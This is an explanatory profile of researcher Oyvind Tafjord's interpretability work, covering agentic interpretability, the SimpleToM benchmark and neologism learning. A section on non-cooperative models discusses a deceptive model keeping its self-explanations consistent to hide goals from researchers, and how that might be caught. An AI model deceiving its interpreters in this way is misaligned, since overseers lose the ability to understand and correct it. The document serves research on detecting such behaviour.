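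Gu is the main link between OLMo and Tafjord's earlier work with Clark. ML Anthology's *Tafjord, Oyvind* page lists a paper by Gu, Tafjord, Clark and others at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 on whether language models apply what they can infer about people's minds.

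## Where does he work now, and what has he said about understanding AI models?

Two papers from June and October 2025 list Tafjord at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research lab, and the October paper also gives him a google.com email address. A September 2025 copy of his AI2 profile still lists him as staff, but that page was probably out of date.

The date of the move and his job title at Google are not public. He probably moved between March and June 2025, since the CodeScientist paper still listed him at AI2, although papers sometimes list where someone did the work instead of their current employer. The last firm date for his affiliation is October 2025. ML Anthology listed two 2026 publications in May of that year, but one is the October 2025 paper and the other is a study he did at AI2. In August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped aside as Google DeepMind's chief executive, as reported in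 Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). The same reshuffle moved some of the lab's teams into Google proper, according to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*, but it is not known whether Tafjord's was one of them.

Both papers are about interpretability, research into what AI models have learned and why they behave as they do. Entailer had shown which statements a model labels as true, but not how it arrives at them.

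### Explanation as a conversation

Much interpretability research looks inside the model. Researchers might search for a "circuit", a group of components that does a particular job, and switch it off to see what changes. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) call such methods "inspective". They propose another approach, in which the model helps people understand it through conversation, much as a teacher helps a student.

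Their definition has three parts. The model takes the initiative, for example by clearing up a point the user hasn't asked about. The explanation develops over many turns. The model also keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, while the user forms a better picture of the model. Keeping track can be as simple as remembering that the user doesn't know what gravitational waves are, or the model could maintain an explicit map of the user's knowledge.

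One of their examples is a version of the chess-playing program AlphaZero built on a language model. It could talk to a player, find out that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and set puzzles slightly beyond the player's level. Been Kim, the first author, had earlier worked with others on extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters. In another example, a model trained on the full history of a software project suggests hypotheses that its developers have missed. These are only proposals, and the paper contains no experiments.

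Kim and colleagues are motivated by the possibility that models may come to know things no person knows, leaving human understanding further behind. They therefore value a person's understanding of the model for its own sake, as well as for practical jobs like debugging. They don't want to replace work on model internals. Of the five authors, Neel Nanda is known for research on circuits, and Noah Fiedel worked on Google's Gemma models.

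### What if the model doesn't cooperate?

Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may be the wrong tool if a model is successfully deceiving people, because conversation could miss the behavior that matters. For high-stakes tasks, such as checking a model for hidden goals, they think inspective methods may work better.

They replied in part that, as of mid-2025, most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, so people should use this period to catch up. They also suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers talk to a model while switching off connections or amplifying activity inside it, and ask it to explain what changed. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers can see. Even without the surgery, they argue, a long conversation gives such a model many chances to contradict itself.

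The surgery is the better of these ideas, but it still depends on inspective methods, because it works only when researchers can check the model's answers against its internals. The argument about long conversations is weaker because Kim and colleagues give no evidence that lying consistently is hard for a language model, and a capable model may be better at it than a person.

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) respond in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that a fluent self-explanation need not reflect what the model actually computed, so a model that is willing to help can still be wrong about itself. Kim and colleagues partly accept this, and compare models to native speakers who talk fluently but can't state the rules of their grammar. They answer that the user can ask the model what it would do in particular cases, and the two can work out the pattern together. This is reasonable, but then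 the evidence comes from the model's behavior in those cases rather than from its account of itself.

The model also has to use what it infers about the user, and some of Tafjord's own work at AI2 is discouraging on this point. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models had to answer whether Mary knows about the mold, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. Many of the best models were right more than 95% of the time about what the person knows. But the accuracy of models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5 fell by at least 30% when they had to predict what the person would do. The best model on that question, o1-preview, got 84.1%. If the same gap exists in teaching, a model could correctly infer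 that a user doesn't know a term and then use it anyway, though newer models may do better.

### How could anyone test it?

Researchers can normally show the same explanation to many people and measure how much it helps. In a conversation, each person's replies change the explanation, so no two people get the same one. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop" and say it makes results hard to reproduce and methods hard to compare.

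They suggest measuring the outcome instead, in a way that depends on the user's goal. Suppose the user wants to improve a model M, and the conversation leads to a changed version M′. If f measures the quality of an answer to an input x, the test is whether, on average,

f(x, M′(x)) > f(x, M(x))

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also improve without anyone understanding it better. If the user wants to learn about the model, a more direct test of understanding is whether the user can predict what it will do. For example, the model's explanation might be that it rates answers in flowery language highly. The user then predicts how the model will rate new answers, and researchers count how often the prediction ĉ matches the model's actual rating c.

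*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes using prediction to train models as well as to test them. An explanation gets a high score if an outside judge can use it to predict what the model will do. Suppose a model refuses every prompt containing the word "bomb" and no others. An accurate description of this poor policy is still a good explanation, because people can use it to predict when the model will refuse too much or too little. This training relies less on the model being cooperative, but it rewards accuracy only on the kinds of input that the judge sees.

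Because tests with people are slow and expensive, Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for users during development. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such tests can be cheap, though it uses "agentic interpretability" differently, for statistical tools that AI agents can read. In its 200 tests, a language model reads a printed description of a statistical model and answers questions such as what the statistical model predicts for a given input. A high score shows that a language model can use the description, but a person might still find it baffling.

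### Teaching a model a new word

Before Tafjord joined them, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Kim had argued that people need new words to talk with AI models about what the models have learned. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this idea, and Hewitt and colleagues published the work at ICLR 2026. A neologism is a newly invented word, such as "doomscrolling". The method works like this:

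1. The researchers freeze a language model, so that none of its existing parameters can change. They mostly used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model with about 4 billion parameters.
2. They add a new word to its vocabulary. The model represents every word by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the new word starts with the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate".
3. They take 700 questions and add "Give me a ___ answer" to each, with the new word in the gap. Each question comes with an answer that has the desired property, such as being one sentence long, and an answer of the model's usual kind.
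4. They train only the new embedding.
5. They ask the model what the word means.
6. They put the model's description into a prompt in place of the word, and check whether it has the same effect.

If e is the new embedding, x is a question containing the new word, y⁺ is the desired answer and y⁻ is the usual one, the fourth step amounts to

choose e to minimize the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

The loss L decreases as the desired answer becomes more probable, both in itself and compared with the usual answer. Training uses only examples of answers, not a definition of the word.

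To measure success, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the model's usual behavior and the training examples the word closed:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score)

For instance, Gemma's answers averaged 787 words, and the examples for "short" averaged 90. The new word closed 105% of this gap, bringing the average to about 55 words. The table gives results for seven properties on 100 new questions and compares the new words with Gemma's descriptions of them.

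| Desired property | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Uses "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refuses to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words closed 92% of the gap on average, and only the word for long answers did badly.

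### What "lack" means to Gemma

The idea of testing the descriptions came from an odd result. The team had trained a word for single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Its answer falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "lack" among the synonyms. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, Hewitt recalls that the team first thought this was a failure.

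Hewitt and colleagues then asked an ordinary copy of Gemma for "a lack answer". The average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65% of the gap with the training examples, which averaged 1.2 sentences. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma replied with little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened answers from a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call words like this "machine-only synonyms", because they affect models in a way that people wouldn't expect.

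So Gemma's explanation of the word was false, but one of its synonyms worked. This is why the sixth step matters. It tests whether the description changes what the model does, which goes further than Entailer's yes-or-no check.

A misleading description can still pass the test. To get the long descriptions, the researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini-2.5-Flash turn the replies into a single instruction. They had trained the word for wrong answers on responses that were factually wrong or otherwise flawed, but its instruction called for things like a random word or string of characters. That instruction closed 127% of the gap, presumably because nonsense is also wrong. Anyone who relied on it would expect gibberish from a model that had learned to give false answers.

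Gemini may also have picked up clues from the style of Gemma's replies. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word for using "like" often, since Gemma probably used "like" often in its answers. The 83% average for long descriptions may therefore overstate how well Gemma can describe what it has learned.

### How far does the method go?

The words were sensitive to phrasing. In a further test on five of the properties, the words closed 101% of the gap when the researchers used the exact phrase from training, but only 75% when they varied the wording and 52% when they asked for two properties at once. Training on a wider range of phrases raised the 75% to 96% and the 52% to 76%.

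A larger model may not need a new embedding. The researchers also tried explaining a made-up word with ten examples in the prompt. When they used Gemma, this closed 46% of the gap for the same five properties, compared with 86% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 96% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

People also already have words for all seven properties. The closest the paper comes to a machine's own concept is a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. That is encouraging for controlling a model, but the hope in the June paper was that people would learn such concepts too. Hewitt writes that the team doesn't yet know under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

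Other researchers have put the method to more practical use. *Skill Neologisms*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses new words to teach a model skills without changing its weights. Changing the weights could damage skills the model already has.

### His own statements on AI safety

Tafjord has no known talks, interviews or posts giving his own views on AI safety, risk or governance. The closest thing is the June 2025 paper, where he and four co-authors warn that human understanding could fall behind AI and that opaque technology tends to deepen social divides. He is listed last, and the paper does not attribute particular arguments to individual authors. AI2's case for open models and Google's public positions are not evidence of what he thinks, because employees can disagree with their employers. Axios, for example, reported widespread pushback from Google DeepMind's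 staff before Hassabis stepped aside.
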